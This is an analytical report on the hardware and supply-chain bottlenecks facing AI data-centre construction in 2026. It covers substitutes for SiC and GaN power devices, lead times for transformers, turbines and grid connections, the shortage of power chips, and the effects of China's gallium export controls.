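SiC is less useful on the low-voltage side, since Infineon's SiC range for servers starts at 400 volts. Silicon is the natural replacement there, though switching to it would lose the 0.2 to 0.3 points that Kasper and colleagues calculated and about a tenth of the maximum power density. If a government cut off gallium, designers could therefore use SiC at high voltages and silicon at low ones.

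Manufacturers could not simply swap the parts on an existing board. Intal and Ebong explain that GaN transistors tolerate only a narrow range of control voltages and are sensitive to how the surrounding wiring is laid out. A different switch needs a new driver circuit, a new layout and new tests for electrical interference. A common reliability test runs devices for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) at 125°C or more. Existing reference designs would shorten the engineering work, but a year is a sensible planning assumption for a manufacturer with no alternative ready.

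### IGBTs in place of SiC in large rectifiers

NVIDIA has already accepted silicon in large rectifiers. Huntington and Tu allow IGBT rectifiers in both the row power centre and the larger outdoor power block. For the outdoor block, they describe adapting the design of a large backup supply by replacing its final stage, which normally produces alternating current, with one that produces 800 VDC. They also consider the "Panama Architecture", which relies more on a special transformer and less on actively controlled switches. This is strong evidence that 800 VDC does not require SiC at this stage, because NVIDIA wants the new system to succeed and does not sell either kind of switch.

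The efficiency loss is less certain. Golden's figures for backup supplies imply a gap of 2 to 4 percentage points between silicon and SiC across two conversions. Compared with SiC, an IGBT rectifier with one conversion might lose 1 to 2 points, and the two-stage version for the outdoor block might lose 2 to 4. Engineers would be adapting a familiar product, but its new output still needs certification. The first row power centres are not due before the third quarter of 2027.

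Infineon takes a different view of power supplies inside racks. According to 郑栩彤, its roadmap allows a mixture of silicon, SiC and GaN in units of up to 18 kilowatts but calls for SiC and GaN from 30 kilowatts upwards. Infineon sells both materials, and Semiconductor Today reports that it has introduced an 18-kilowatt power supply design and a 30-kilowatt rectifier board. Its roadmap could still be right about compact rack units without contradicting NVIDIA, whose IGBT rectifiers would have more room outside the racks. The units in NVIDIA's first power rack are rated at 18.3 kilowatts, near the bottom of the disputed range.

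Veereddy and Cherkasov go much further, concluding that "AI cannot run without SiC MOSFETs", the standard type of SiC switch. Their own numbers do not support this. They estimate that using Infineon's newest 650-volt SiC devices in the rectifiers of every data centre in the world would save 2.9 terawatt-hours over five years, or about 0.58 terawatt-hours a year. That is 0.14% of the 416 terawatt-hours that Song and colleagues say data centres used in 2024.

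### Keeping alternating current

For current racks, the simplest replacement for 800 VDC equipment is the alternating-current system that most data centres already have. NVIDIA's current racks still accept it, so it needs no redesign. The newer direct-current system, by contrast, has certification problems. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, finds that the industry has not agreed on grounding, fault protection or equipment ratings for direct current.

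An operator who keeps alternating current gives up some efficiency and has to buy more copper. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the efficiency gain from 800 VDC at up to 5%, a figure from NVIDIA. It also notes that separate alternating-current feeds take up space and complicate protection. Keeping alternating current does not remove every SiC or GaN device, because some makers use them in ordinary rack power supplies, but silicon versions of those supplies exist.

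### What a five-point loss does to a gigawatt site

Suppose a site has a fixed grid connection of one gigawatt, and its conversion efficiency falls from 95% to 90%. Leaving cooling aside, the power that reaches the processors falls from 950 to 900 megawatts, a loss of about 5%.

Cooling does not change that percentage. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, whether in a converter or in a processor. If the site needs $k$ watts of cooling power for each watt that enters the power path, the power available for computing is

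$$C = \frac{\eta\,G}{1+k},$$

where $G$ is the grid connection and $\eta$ is the conversion efficiency. With $k = 0.2$, computing power falls from about 792 to 750 megawatts. That is 42 megawatts instead of 50, but still about 5%.

Five points is close to the worst case for these four replacements:

| Replacement | Efficiency lost | Computing power lost at a 1 GW site, before cooling | Other main cost | Likely time needed |
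|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon for GaN in rack supplies | 0.6–2 points | 6–20 MW | Bulkier supplies | About a year without a ready design |
| SiC for GaN, with silicon at low voltages | 0.2–0.3 points | 2–3 MW | Somewhat larger converters | About a year without a ready design |
| IGBTs for SiC in large rectifiers | 1–4 points | 10–40 MW | Floor space outside the racks | Third quarter of 2027 at the earliest |
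| Alternating current for 800 VDC | Up to 5 points | Up to 50 MW | More copper and cabling | None for current racks |

Silicon devices are usually cheaper than SiC or GaN, so most of the expense of using them instead comes from larger parts, engineering work and lost computing capacity. To recover 50 megawatts at 90% efficiency, a builder would need about 56 megawatts of extra grid capacity. This would cost roughly $610 million to $670 million at the $11 million to $12 million per megawatt that Song and colleagues list for construction in Virginia. That is only about 6% of what the original site would cost at the same rate.

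Losing the processors would be far worse, because a new site without any would have 950 megawatts available but could do no computing. Losing one processor in nineteen would reduce computing as much as the five-point fall in efficiency would.

### Where the arithmetic fails

These percentages apply only if the replacement fits, and in the densest racks it may not. NVIDIA's 110-kilowatt shelf can be as little as three rack units high, so a 330-kilowatt rack needs at least nine units for power conversion. If silicon supplies took up 80% more room, as the Delta figure suggests, they would need about 16. For a one-megawatt rack, the same calculation gives about 27 units with current shelves and 49 with silicon ones, which would leave no space for processors in an ordinary rack.

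Builders could move the rectifiers into a separate rack, but that does not help with the converters that have to stay close to the chips. They could also spread the processors over more racks, but this can slow down the computing because NVIDIA's copper links between processors work only over short distances.

Native 800-volt racks are the hardest case because they have to lower the voltage on the server tray. Lee and colleagues note that voltage regulators already take up most of the space on a processor board. If a silicon converter is too large for that board, the design fails. The fallback would then be NVIDIA's planned 570-kilowatt rack, which keeps the 54-volt bus but has fewer processors in each tightly connected group.

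### The transformer trap

Solid-state transformers could ease the shortage of conventional ones, but they need SiC for their high-voltage stages, and China makes over 85% of the advanced magnetic parts they use. Their advantage, as Golden points out, is that they contain almost no grain-oriented electrical steel. North America's only producer of this steel can make 240,000 tonnes a year, less than half of the estimated 489,000 tonnes the region uses.

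NVIDIA has two designs for the outdoor power block, and each depends on a part the other avoids. The first uses a conventional transformer, which is scarce, with IGBT rectifiers that need no SiC. The second replaces that transformer and its large steel core with a solid-state transformer that depends on SiC. Engineers could build the solid-state transformer with silicon IGBTs instead, but these switch more slowly, so its internal transformers would have to be larger.

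Solid-state transformers will not do much to relieve the steel shortage before about 2029, when NVIDIA expects versions that accept the 34,500 volts common at large AI sites. Until then, a builder would have to add a conventional transformer in front, which would still use the scarce steel, or distribute power around the site at a lower voltage. At 13,800 volts, the cables would carry two and a half times as much current for the same power.

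Reliability is another obstacle. Lee and colleagues explain that when a silicon switch fails in a suitable package, the melted material can form a conducting path, so the other switches in the chain keep working until a technician replaces the failed one. SiC switches do not yet fail so predictably, so designers may need to add spare cells. The size advantage is also uncertain. Golden says a solid-state transformer can be as little as one-fourteenth the size of the equipment it replaces, whereas Lee and colleagues cite studies that put it at about a third of the volume.

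Depending on SiC is not clearly worse today than depending on electrical steel. China makes more than half of the world's electrical steel but had a smaller share of SiC substrates in 2024, and Wolfspeed has idle capacity in the United States. But a site designed around solid-state transformers may have no room for anything else if SiC supplies fail. Because both designs deliver 800 VDC, an operator could reserve space for a conventional transformer and IGBT rectifiers, but this would give up most of the space saved by the solid-state design.

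## Find out which equipment is delaying construction now

Waits for large transformers, gas turbines and grid connections are delaying AI data centres in late 2026. Ordinary silicon power chips are also scarce, but buyers can still get them within the time it takes to build a site. Accounts of delayed sites do not list a shortage of SiC, GaN or gallium as a cause.

### Compare the lead time with the schedule

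A long lead time, the time from order to delivery, doesn't always delay a project. It does so only if the equipment arrives after builders need it. For each input, the delay is

$$D = o + L - n,$$

where $o$ is the order date, $L$ the lead time and $n$ the date when builders need the item. If $D$ is negative, the item arrives early. The input with the largest positive $D$ is the bottleneck, and getting anything else sooner will not open the site any earlier.

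The median American data centre takes about 18 months from land clearing to completion, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. Suppose builders need the main transformer and the switchgear by month 15, to leave time for installation and tests. A transformer with a lead time of 128 weeks, ordered on the day land clearing starts, arrives in month 29 and makes the site 14 months late. Ordering it 14 months before clearing starts avoids that delay. Switchgear with a lead time of 44 weeks can be ordered on the day clearing starts and still arrive in month 10, five months early.

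Experienced developers order equipment early. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies now reserve transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site. More than four years can pass between buying land and opening a data centre, so even a three-year wait for equipment need not delay the opening. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes a bolder case: Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. Long lead times therefore most hurt newcomers and anyone who cannot pay a deposit years in advance.

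An analyst can also look at what is sitting idle. Processors in storage, like Amazon's, suggest that power or buildings are the bottleneck, while a finished hall with electricity but no processors suggests that chips are. Stored processors don't prove that processors are plentiful, though, because one company can have more than it can power while others cannot buy enough. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI accelerators need, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

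### Transformers, turbines and grid connections

The most quoted transformer lead times are more than a year old. They come from a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie (2025) for the second quarter of 2025, which found averages of 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for generator step-up transformers (144 according to Power Magazine). Step-up transformers raise the voltage at power plants, so a data centre needs its own only if it generates electricity on site. Articles still presented these averages as current in August 2026, although Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* shows that the wait for power transformers had fallen by 10 weeks in one quarter.

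Newer figures vary, partly because they cover different sizes. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts lead times above 12 months for most power transformers and above 24 months for the largest. Business Report gives an average of more than three years for step-up units, and PwC analysts cited in pv magazine (2026) put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. It is reasonable to plan for two to three years for a large transformer, and four in a bad case. The smaller transformers that serve local networks are easier to get. Their lead times peaked above 100 weeks in 2023 and have since eased, according to CWIEME Berlin, a trade fair for makers of electrical equipment.

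A single component can delay a whole transformer. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of three to five years for the bushings (insulated connections) of tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage. Several large manufacturers have also sold the capacity of their main production lines three to four years ahead.

New factories will ease the transformer shortage slowly, because they take two to three years to build. Rystad Energy expects nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new transformer manufacturing capacity in 2026. One gigavolt-ampere of transformers can carry roughly a gigawatt, but each gigawatt of AI demand requires several gigavolt-amperes because power passes through several transformers between a power plant and a server. Utilities need new transformers too. Gordon (2026), in *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, expects the US shortage to last through 2030.

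That forecast depends on how fast electricity demand grows. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University calculate that if demand stays high, the United States will have almost 15% fewer transformers than it needs over the next four years (reported in Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). If trade disruption also cut supplies of materials, the gap would widen to about 25%. If demand grew modestly, there would be enough transformers. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the expected equipment shortfall, so a slowdown in AI construction would greatly reduce it.

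Gas turbines have longer waits. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) cites quotes of four to seven years, depending on the turbine model. Worldwide turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Turbines delay a data centre directly if it plans its own gas plant, and indirectly if the local utility needs a new plant to serve it.

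Getting a grid connection can take longer than getting any piece of equipment. Newkirk and colleagues find queues of more than five years in some US regions, and Knuhtsen and colleagues give seven to ten years for several metropolitan areas. The queues contain many projects that nobody will build. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand, and SemiAnalysis considers 311 gigawatts of data-centre demand there "phantom". These requests still slow genuine projects, because the operator must study how each one would affect the grid. Texas has begun to discourage them by charging at least $100,000 for a study and asking for proof that the developer controls the land.

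In June, *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026) presented an IEA "timeline of bottlenecks" that combines these constraints. The timeline has six entries, on a scale that extends to six years. Four concern electricity: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. The other two are memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory in one unit. Power semiconductors are not on the list. The IEA separately warns that power electronics depend on inputs from a few producers, notably in China, but that warning concerns possible chokepoints, not present delays.

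### Will half of the capacity due in 2026 arrive late?

The research firm Sightline Climate (2026), which tracks large data centres announced since 2024, predicted delays to data-centre capacity worldwide. In early 2026 many news outlets misreported this as a prediction that up to half of the US capacity due that year would be late or cancelled.

Sightline's *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) concluded that 30 to 50% of the data center capacity scheduled for 2026 would probably not open before the end of the year. Developers had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts across roughly 140 projects, but only about 5 gigawatts were under construction in February, with no visible building work on the other 11. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity had slipped, and another 10% of projects had quietly moved their dates.

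A project counted as delayed if it missed that date, so one that opened in January 2027 would count the same as one that opened in 2029. The range is also Wang's judgement, not a direct result of the construction data. Wang gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months. At that pace, if work had not begun by late February, none of the 11 gigawatts could have opened in 2026, and 69% of the capacity would be late. Wang's range is lower than that, which makes sense only if some sites were further along than they looked or their builders were unusually fast.

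Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that many sites were further along. They trace the American version of the claim to an April Bloomberg article, which used Sightline's figures of about 12 gigawatts due in the United States and 5 under construction. Using satellite images, they found that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Over six months, their forecasts had changed by only about 1% for the largest companies' North American sites and by less than 5% for rented data centres. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, so it has a reason to criticize Sightline's. But satellite images are better evidence of construction than press releases, and both firms agree that new developers are the most likely to be late.

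Repetition has made the estimate look stronger than it is. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same range from a firm called Currence. Currence's figures match Sightline's, including the 777 projects tracked, so they are not independent confirmation. They also show no construction progress after five months, which suggests that nobody had updated them.

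Latitude Media reports that Sightline's researchers blamed the delay on power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, but they did not say how much each contributed. Sightline's estimate therefore does not support the claim that a transformer shortage delayed half of the year's capacity.

Three projects that SemiAnalysis examined had mixed causes:

- In New Jersey, a developer promised 50 megawatts in four months and probably took ten or eleven. An executive attributed two months of the delay to late deliveries by suppliers. Much of the rest went on installing and testing electrical and cooling equipment.
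- In Denton, Texas, the owner cited permits, weather and construction problems, as well as a redesign to suit new NVIDIA hardware. SemiAnalysis also suspects that a transformer exploded.
- In New Mexico, an Oracle campus could not get air permits for its gas turbines in time and switched to fuel cells. It then lacked an approved pipeline to supply them. SemiAnalysis now expects its first power in 2029.

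Local opposition is harder to weigh. The research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that developers delayed or cancelled in the first three months of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The property firm CBRE rates community relations as a constraint "on par with power procurement", according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. But Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that most of the defeated projects existed only on paper and had ordered no equipment. If so, opposition affects the number of future sites more than the capacity opening this year.

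### The shortage of power chips

The power semiconductors known to be scarce in 2026 are mostly ordinary silicon devices. In July, *AI server demand tightens power device supply* (Liu, 2026) reported that standard lead times had risen from 180 to 270 days. The article is about Cystech Electronics, a Taiwanese designer of diodes and MOSFETs, the most common power transistors. It attributes the longer waits to rush orders and a lack of spare capacity at the factories that make and package the chips. One designer's suppliers do not represent the whole market, but *AI“吃电”！20家芯片厂商集体涨价，英飞凌回应* (Qian, 2026) also reported waits of about a year for some products.

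Prices rose several times. Qian reports that about 20 chipmakers started a new round of increases in mid-2026, typically of 10 to 25%. In the previous round, prices of some power components for AI servers had risen by as much as 85%. The shortage also reached simpler parts such as capacitors. AI servers use three to ten times as many capacitors as ordinary servers, according to an analyst quoted in *Beyond GPUs* (Chen, 2026). The Japanese manufacturer Murata planned to raise some capacitor prices by 10 to 40%.

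Infineon told Qian that its latest price increase mainly reflected higher costs, such as raw materials. Higher costs cannot fully explain the tight market, however. Five weeks later, Infineon said that demand for its AI power chips exceeded supply and that leading customers were signing agreements to reserve capacity for several years (Chen, 2026, *Infineon sees AI demand outpacing supply as customers lock in long-term capacity*). *AI drives power semiconductors into at least a two-year shortage* (Liu, 2026) reports that chip suppliers expect supply to stay tight for years and prices to rise more than once, though suppliers benefit when customers believe this.

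Some of the demand is probably not real. Qian reports that buyers are ordering more than they need because they fear shortages and higher prices. Even buyers who order only what they need have to order more when lead times lengthen. A manufacturer that uses 1,000 chips a day needs 180,000 on order when delivery takes 180 days, and 270,000 when it takes 270. To make up the difference within three months, it has to order 2,000 a day instead of 1,000, although it is using no more chips. Suppliers see orders double and quote even longer lead times, which sets off another round of orders. Buyers who place the same order with two suppliers and plan to cancel one inflate demand further.

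Double ordering seems unlikely to explain the whole shortage. Qian cites Morgan Stanley's finding that inventories are low, whereas hoarding would eventually raise them. Multi-year reservations are also harder to abandon than ordinary orders. If buyers cancel many orders and inventories rise quickly once lead times fall, much of the demand in 2026 was precautionary.

We can infer little about SiC or GaN from these figures. Wolfspeed still has a largely empty SiC factory, and the July rise in substrate prices affected only 150-millimetre wafers. Infineon told Qian that its SiC plant in Malaysia can switch to making GaN, so a shortage of one material wouldn't necessarily mean waiting for a new factory. Infineon's capacity reservations cover AI power chips in general, which may include silicon, SiC and GaN.

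The silicon shortage weakens the main fallback if SiC or GaN supplies fail, which is to use silicon parts instead. Morgan Stanley expects little new capacity for silicon IGBTs and MOSFETs over the next three years, because chipmakers are investing in specialised products for AI. A manufacturer that lost its GaN supply would have to redesign its converters and then compete for already scarce silicon parts.

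Power chips are not yet the bottleneck for new buildings. Chips ordered when land clearing begins arrive in month nine if the lead time is 270 days, or in month 12 if it is a year. If the site needs power supplies by month 15, the one-year wait leaves three months to build them. That is tight, and a further increase in lead times could delay construction.

### Does a lack of power stop growth?

The research group Epoch AI has argued that people exaggerate the problem. Its *AI energy use* lists a December 2025 essay whose subtitle calls power "less of a bottleneck than you think". On this view, a lack of power delays projects and makes them more expensive but does not stop AI computing from growing.

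The price of computing helps explain why this could be right. An NVIDIA B200 processor draws about a kilowatt, and Epoch AI estimates that processors account for about 40% of an AI data centre's power, so each B200 needs about 2.5 kilowatts in total. At an assumed grid price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 25 cents an hour, while renting a B200 cost $6.01 an hour in October.

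Developers can therefore afford very expensive electricity if it comes sooner. Newkirk and colleagues modelled off-grid sites powered by solar panels and batteries, and their figures imply an average cost of about 41 cents per kilowatt-hour for the direct-current version. That would raise the B200's electricity bill to about $1.03 an hour, which is $6,800 a year more than with grid power. Waiting a year for the grid loses about $53,000 in rent per chip, enough to cover the extra electricity cost for nearly eight years. Rental prices may fall, and rent is not profit, but the difference is large. After counting the value of lost computing time, Newkirk and colleagues find that this solar design is the cheapest option in 85% of US locations, or 55% if gas plants arrive faster than expected.

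Latitude Media reports that only 3% of the data centres due in 2026 planned to rely solely on their own power. More developers are now ordering equipment for on-site generation. SemiAnalysis counts 75 gigawatts of firm orders for AI sites, about 20 of them from the second quarter of 2026. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. Part of the gap is because a site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, and because SemiAnalysis does not count only gas. The IEA also doubts that on-site gas is always faster than connecting to the grid, given the wait for turbines.

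Construction data from 2026 support Epoch AI's view that growth continues. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), nearly 6 gigawatts of large data centres opened in 2025, a record, and Sightline expected 2026 to beat it. Even if 30% to 50% of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 were late, as Sightline estimated, about 8 to 11 gigawatts would still open, between a third more and nearly twice as much as in 2025.

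Other measures show rapid growth. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that the capacity of specialised AI data centres had more than tripled in 18 months. CBRE (2026) counted a record 7,481 megawatts under construction in eight main North American markets in the first half of 2026, up 24.8% after power-related delays had briefly slowed building in late 2025. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI separately reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Computing can grow faster than the power supply because chips are becoming more efficient.

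But growth does not prove that power has no effect, since construction might have been faster without the delays. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030, an average of about 25% a year. The IEA says bottlenecks have made more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. Epoch AI has itself predicted that computing will grow more slowly as clusters get larger, because a site of more than a gigawatt usually takes several years to build. The evidence therefore supports a limit on the speed of growth, but not a forecast that growth will stop.

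The delays also affect some buyers more than others. Suppliers of on-site power equipment now commonly ask for 10 to 15% of the price in advance to hold a place in the queue, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Yury Dvorkin, one of the Johns Hopkins researchers, expects transformers to go first to whoever pays the most. A large AI company may therefore open its site on time by getting equipment ahead of a small utility or a new developer.

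### Which inputs are bottlenecks today

The table compares each input with an 18-month build. The switchgear figure is from mid-2025, and SemiAnalysis reported in June 2026 that most critical electrical equipment still took more than a year.

| Input | Lead time | Effect on construction in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Over 5 years in some regions, 7–10 in several cities | Bottleneck where the local grid is full |
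| Gas turbines | 4–7 years | Bottleneck for new gas plants without earlier orders |
| Large transformers | 2–3 years, up to 4 | Bottleneck for developers who order late |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks or more | Delays some sites, but rarely the longest wait |
| Silicon power chips | 9–12 months | Scarce and expensive, but not yet a bottleneck |
| SiC devices | No reliable average | Not a bottleneck; concentrated at the substrate stage |
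| GaN devices | No reliable average | Not a bottleneck; one Chinese firm leads production |
| Gallium | No reliable average | Not a bottleneck; almost all primary metal comes from China |

Efforts to get around today's bottlenecks can create new chokepoints. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that American developers are quietly buying Chinese electrical equipment because it arrives sooner, and that xAI probably uses transformers or circuit breakers from the Chinese manufacturer Sieyuan. These purchases shorten the wait but give China more influence over a product that several other countries make, which an analyst who looked only at lead times would miss.

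## Check what past supply cuts did

Gallium isn't delaying any data centre today, although China has required licences to export it since August 2023 and banned sales to the United States outright for 11 months. Prices outside China rose several-fold, but there is no record of a data centre or maker of power converters stopping work for lack of the metal. By contrast, when China blocked exports of much cheaper silicon chips in October 2025, a car factory in Mexico stopped within 24 days.

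### How the gallium controls changed

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the Netherlands and Japan joined in March 2023. From 1 August 2023, Chinese exporters needed a licence to ship gallium or germanium, a metal used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. The rules named no target country. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025), a report from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, describes them as China's first significant response to the chip restrictions. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* calls this first step "largely a warning shot".

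On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls again, China's commerce ministry issued a notice banning exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to US military users or for military purposes. The ministry also said that China would in principle refuse to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any US buyer. According to Wachtmeister, the notice also effectively banned shipping the goods to the United States through other countries.

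China suspended the second clause after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan in October 2025. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026) reports that the suspension began in November 2025 and was due to end on 27 November 2026, but that the ministry extended it on 24 November to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the first clause stayed in force.

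| Period | Civilian sales to the United States | Export licence | Ban on US military users |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to December 2024 | Decided case by case | Required | Not yet |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | Refused in principle | Required | In force |
| November 2025 to 27 January 2027 | Decided case by case | Required | In force |

China's latest extension of the suspension is short. In Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, says the new end date roughly matches the end of the wider trade truce on 10 January. A day after China announced the extension, the United States said it planned new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China.

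### A suspended ban did not restore trade

Chinese customs data show no shipments of gallium metal to the United States since June 2023. Direct trade therefore stopped about 17 months before the formal ban, and it didn't restart when China suspended the ban. Wachtmeister finds that the Netherlands also faced a complete but unofficial ban.

The first sign of a change came in December 2026. AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites three people familiar with the matter who said China had approved one gallium shipment to the United States. Two of them said it was less than a tonne. The United States uses about 19 tonnes a year, so the shipment would last less than three weeks. China approved it around the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, a year after the suspension began. Nobody outside the Chinese government seems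 to know whether it has approved any others.

The licensing requirement therefore matters more than the ban. Officials can stop trade without announcing anything by leaving applications unanswered, and can release a small amount when relations improve. Counting only the days a ban was in force would miss most of the period in which the United States received no direct shipments.

Japan had a similar experience in 2026, after a quarrel with China over Taiwan and security. China exported no gallium to Japan for four months, according to *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026). It then sent 6 tonnes in May, when Japan was its only foreign buyer. Germanium exports to Japan remained on hold.

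### Exports and prices

China's gallium exports fell in late 2023, while companies were still applying for licences, and recovered in 2024 as the ministry granted them. The USGS gallium data sheet of January 2025, by Laura Dair, reports that every export needed a committed end user. This made it hard for traders outside China to rebuild general stocks, even while China was exporting.

Exports fell much further in 2025. Wachtmeister describes them as near zero throughout the year, but AsiaOne reports more than 15 tonnes for October alone, which is above the 2022 average of about 13 tonnes a month (a net 159 tonnes for the year). Wachtmeister's data may have ended before October. In April 2026, China's exports to all countries totaled three kilograms.

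Swings this large make a single month's figure almost useless. They also matter less to converter makers than their size might make it seem, because GaN transistors need only about 11 kilograms of gallium per gigawatt of AI computing. The 6 tonnes that Japan received in May would be enough for more than 500 gigawatts.

Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, show in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* that gallium prices inside and outside China moved together until July 2023. In the first phase of the controls, the price inside China rose as well, from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024. After China banned exports to the US, the two markets separated, with a surplus inside China and a shortage outside. Wachtmeister reports that the European price had risen 365% by late 2025. *价格涨近10倍，西方折腾三年还绕不开中国* (2026),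 an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 that cites Reuters, says that by September 2026 gallium and germanium prices outside China were nine to ten times what they had been when the controls began.

American importers paid far less than these market prices. The average value of imported metal rose 59%, from $365 a kilogram in 2023 to $580 in 2025.

Wachtmeister suggests that cheap metal at home may be one of China's aims, because it favours Chinese manufacturers over foreign ones. The advantage is negligible for GaN power chips, since the 95 micrograms of gallium in a Navitas chip cost about 0.015 cents at $1,572 a kilogram, AlCircle's average price outside China for January 2026. Makers of solid GaAs wafers have more reason to worry, because the 31 grams in a 150-millimetre wafer would have cost about $7 at the Chinese price of June 2023 and $49 at the January 2026 price outside China.

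### How American buyers got their gallium

American buyers turned to other countries, and had begun to do so before the controls of August 2023. China supplied 53% of US imports of gallium metal in 2018–21 but only 21% in 2019–22. Kumar and Kotasthane interpret this as a sharp fall in 2022. But the figures are four-year averages, so the drop could equally reflect unusually large purchases from China in 2018, which only the first average includes.

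US imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, even though the ban was in force for most of that year. AsiaOne reports that the United States has relied more on Canada and Japan, which largely produce recycled or reclaimed gallium. Cutting, polishing and etching turn much of the gallium in a GaAs plant into scrap, which refiners can purify and sell again. If 60% of the metal entering a plant were recovered this way, one tonne of new gallium would support 2.5 tonnes of use over repeated rounds. Recycling can greatly extend a small supply, but the supply still runs down if no new metal arrives.

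Import statistics cannot distinguish recycled gallium from Chinese metal that passed through other countries despite the transhipment rule. If recycling supplied most of the metal, China's ban worked as written and mattered little, but if Chinese metal was getting through, stricter enforcement could still disrupt supply.

### Did anyone stop production?

There is no public record of a data centre, power-supply manufacturer or GaN chip factory stopping for lack of gallium. Companies might keep shortages quiet, and small firms' troubles might not reach the news. But listed companies have to tell investors about serious interruptions, and Infineon and Texas Instruments were developing GaN production on larger wafers while the controls were in force. ChinaTalk does not attribute TSMC's exit to gallium either.

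The statistics support the same conclusion, though they are weaker evidence than they look. Reported US gallium consumption was 17.8 tonnes in 2023, 18.7 in 2024 and about 19 in 2025. Consumers' stocks rose from 2.8 tonnes at the end of 2022 to 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, whereas firms short of gallium would have used up their stocks. Kumar and Kotasthane conclude from the steady consumption that China can "hardly claim any success" on this measure.

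They also say that the consumption figure includes the gallium in wafers, but it can't include the gallium in imported GaAs wafers. Those wafers contained roughly 200 tonnes of gallium in 2022, ten times the reported consumption for that year. Wafer imports then fell from 424 tonnes in 2022 to 163 in 2023 and 110 in 2025. The consumption figure can't settle the question because it leaves out this drop, the only large physical decline in the American figures.

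The timing suggests that the controls did not start the decline. At the 2022 rate, American firms would have imported about 247 tonnes of wafers between January and July 2023, before licensing began. They imported 163 tonnes in the whole year, so the fall must have begun before August. China had also directly supplied less than 5% of these wafers. Expensive gallium may have kept imports low afterwards by raising costs for wafer makers elsewhere, but the figures don't show how much of the later decline it caused.

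Official figures cover metal and wafers, not finished chips, so they are only weak evidence about chip production. US gallium use in integrated circuits fell by about 0.9 tonnes from 2024 to 2025, and its share of total US consumption fell from 79% to 73%. Use in lasers, LEDs and similar devices rose by about 1.2 tonnes. A general shortage would probably have reduced both, so a shift in demand is the simpler explanation.

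观察者网 reports that S&P Global, a data and ratings company, expects gallium supply outside China to fall 678 tonnes short of demand at the end of 2026. Even if China repeated its October 2025 exports every month, it would export only about 180 tonnes a year. If foreign factories needed almost four times that amount in new metal, many of them would already have closed. The forecast may count demand that recycled gallium already meets.

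### The US Geological Survey's model

A month before China banned gallium and germanium exports to the US, the US Geological Survey estimated what it would cost if China exported neither metal to anyone for a year. The agency's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) first estimates the new price and quantity of each metal outside China, then traces the shortage through the American economy.

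The first stage depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and sellers react to price. For gallium, the USGS estimates that a 1% price rise increases supply by 0.40% and reduces demand by 0.53%. Let $s$ be the lost supply, after any release of stocks, as a share of previous consumption outside China. The new price $P'$ then satisfies

$$s = \left(\frac{P'}{P}\right)^{0.40} - \left(\frac{P'}{P}\right)^{-0.53},$$

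where $P$ is the old price. The first term is what the remaining suppliers and the lost Chinese supply would together have offered at the new price, and the second is what buyers still want. In a complete cut the price rises to about 2.6 times its old level. The two terms are then about 1.46 and 0.60, so buyers outside China use roughly 40% less gallium. The 1.46 also contains an assumption that is easy to miss. Producers outside China must raise their output by an amount equal to 46% of what that part of the world used before, which takes nearly all the spare capacity that the model gives them.

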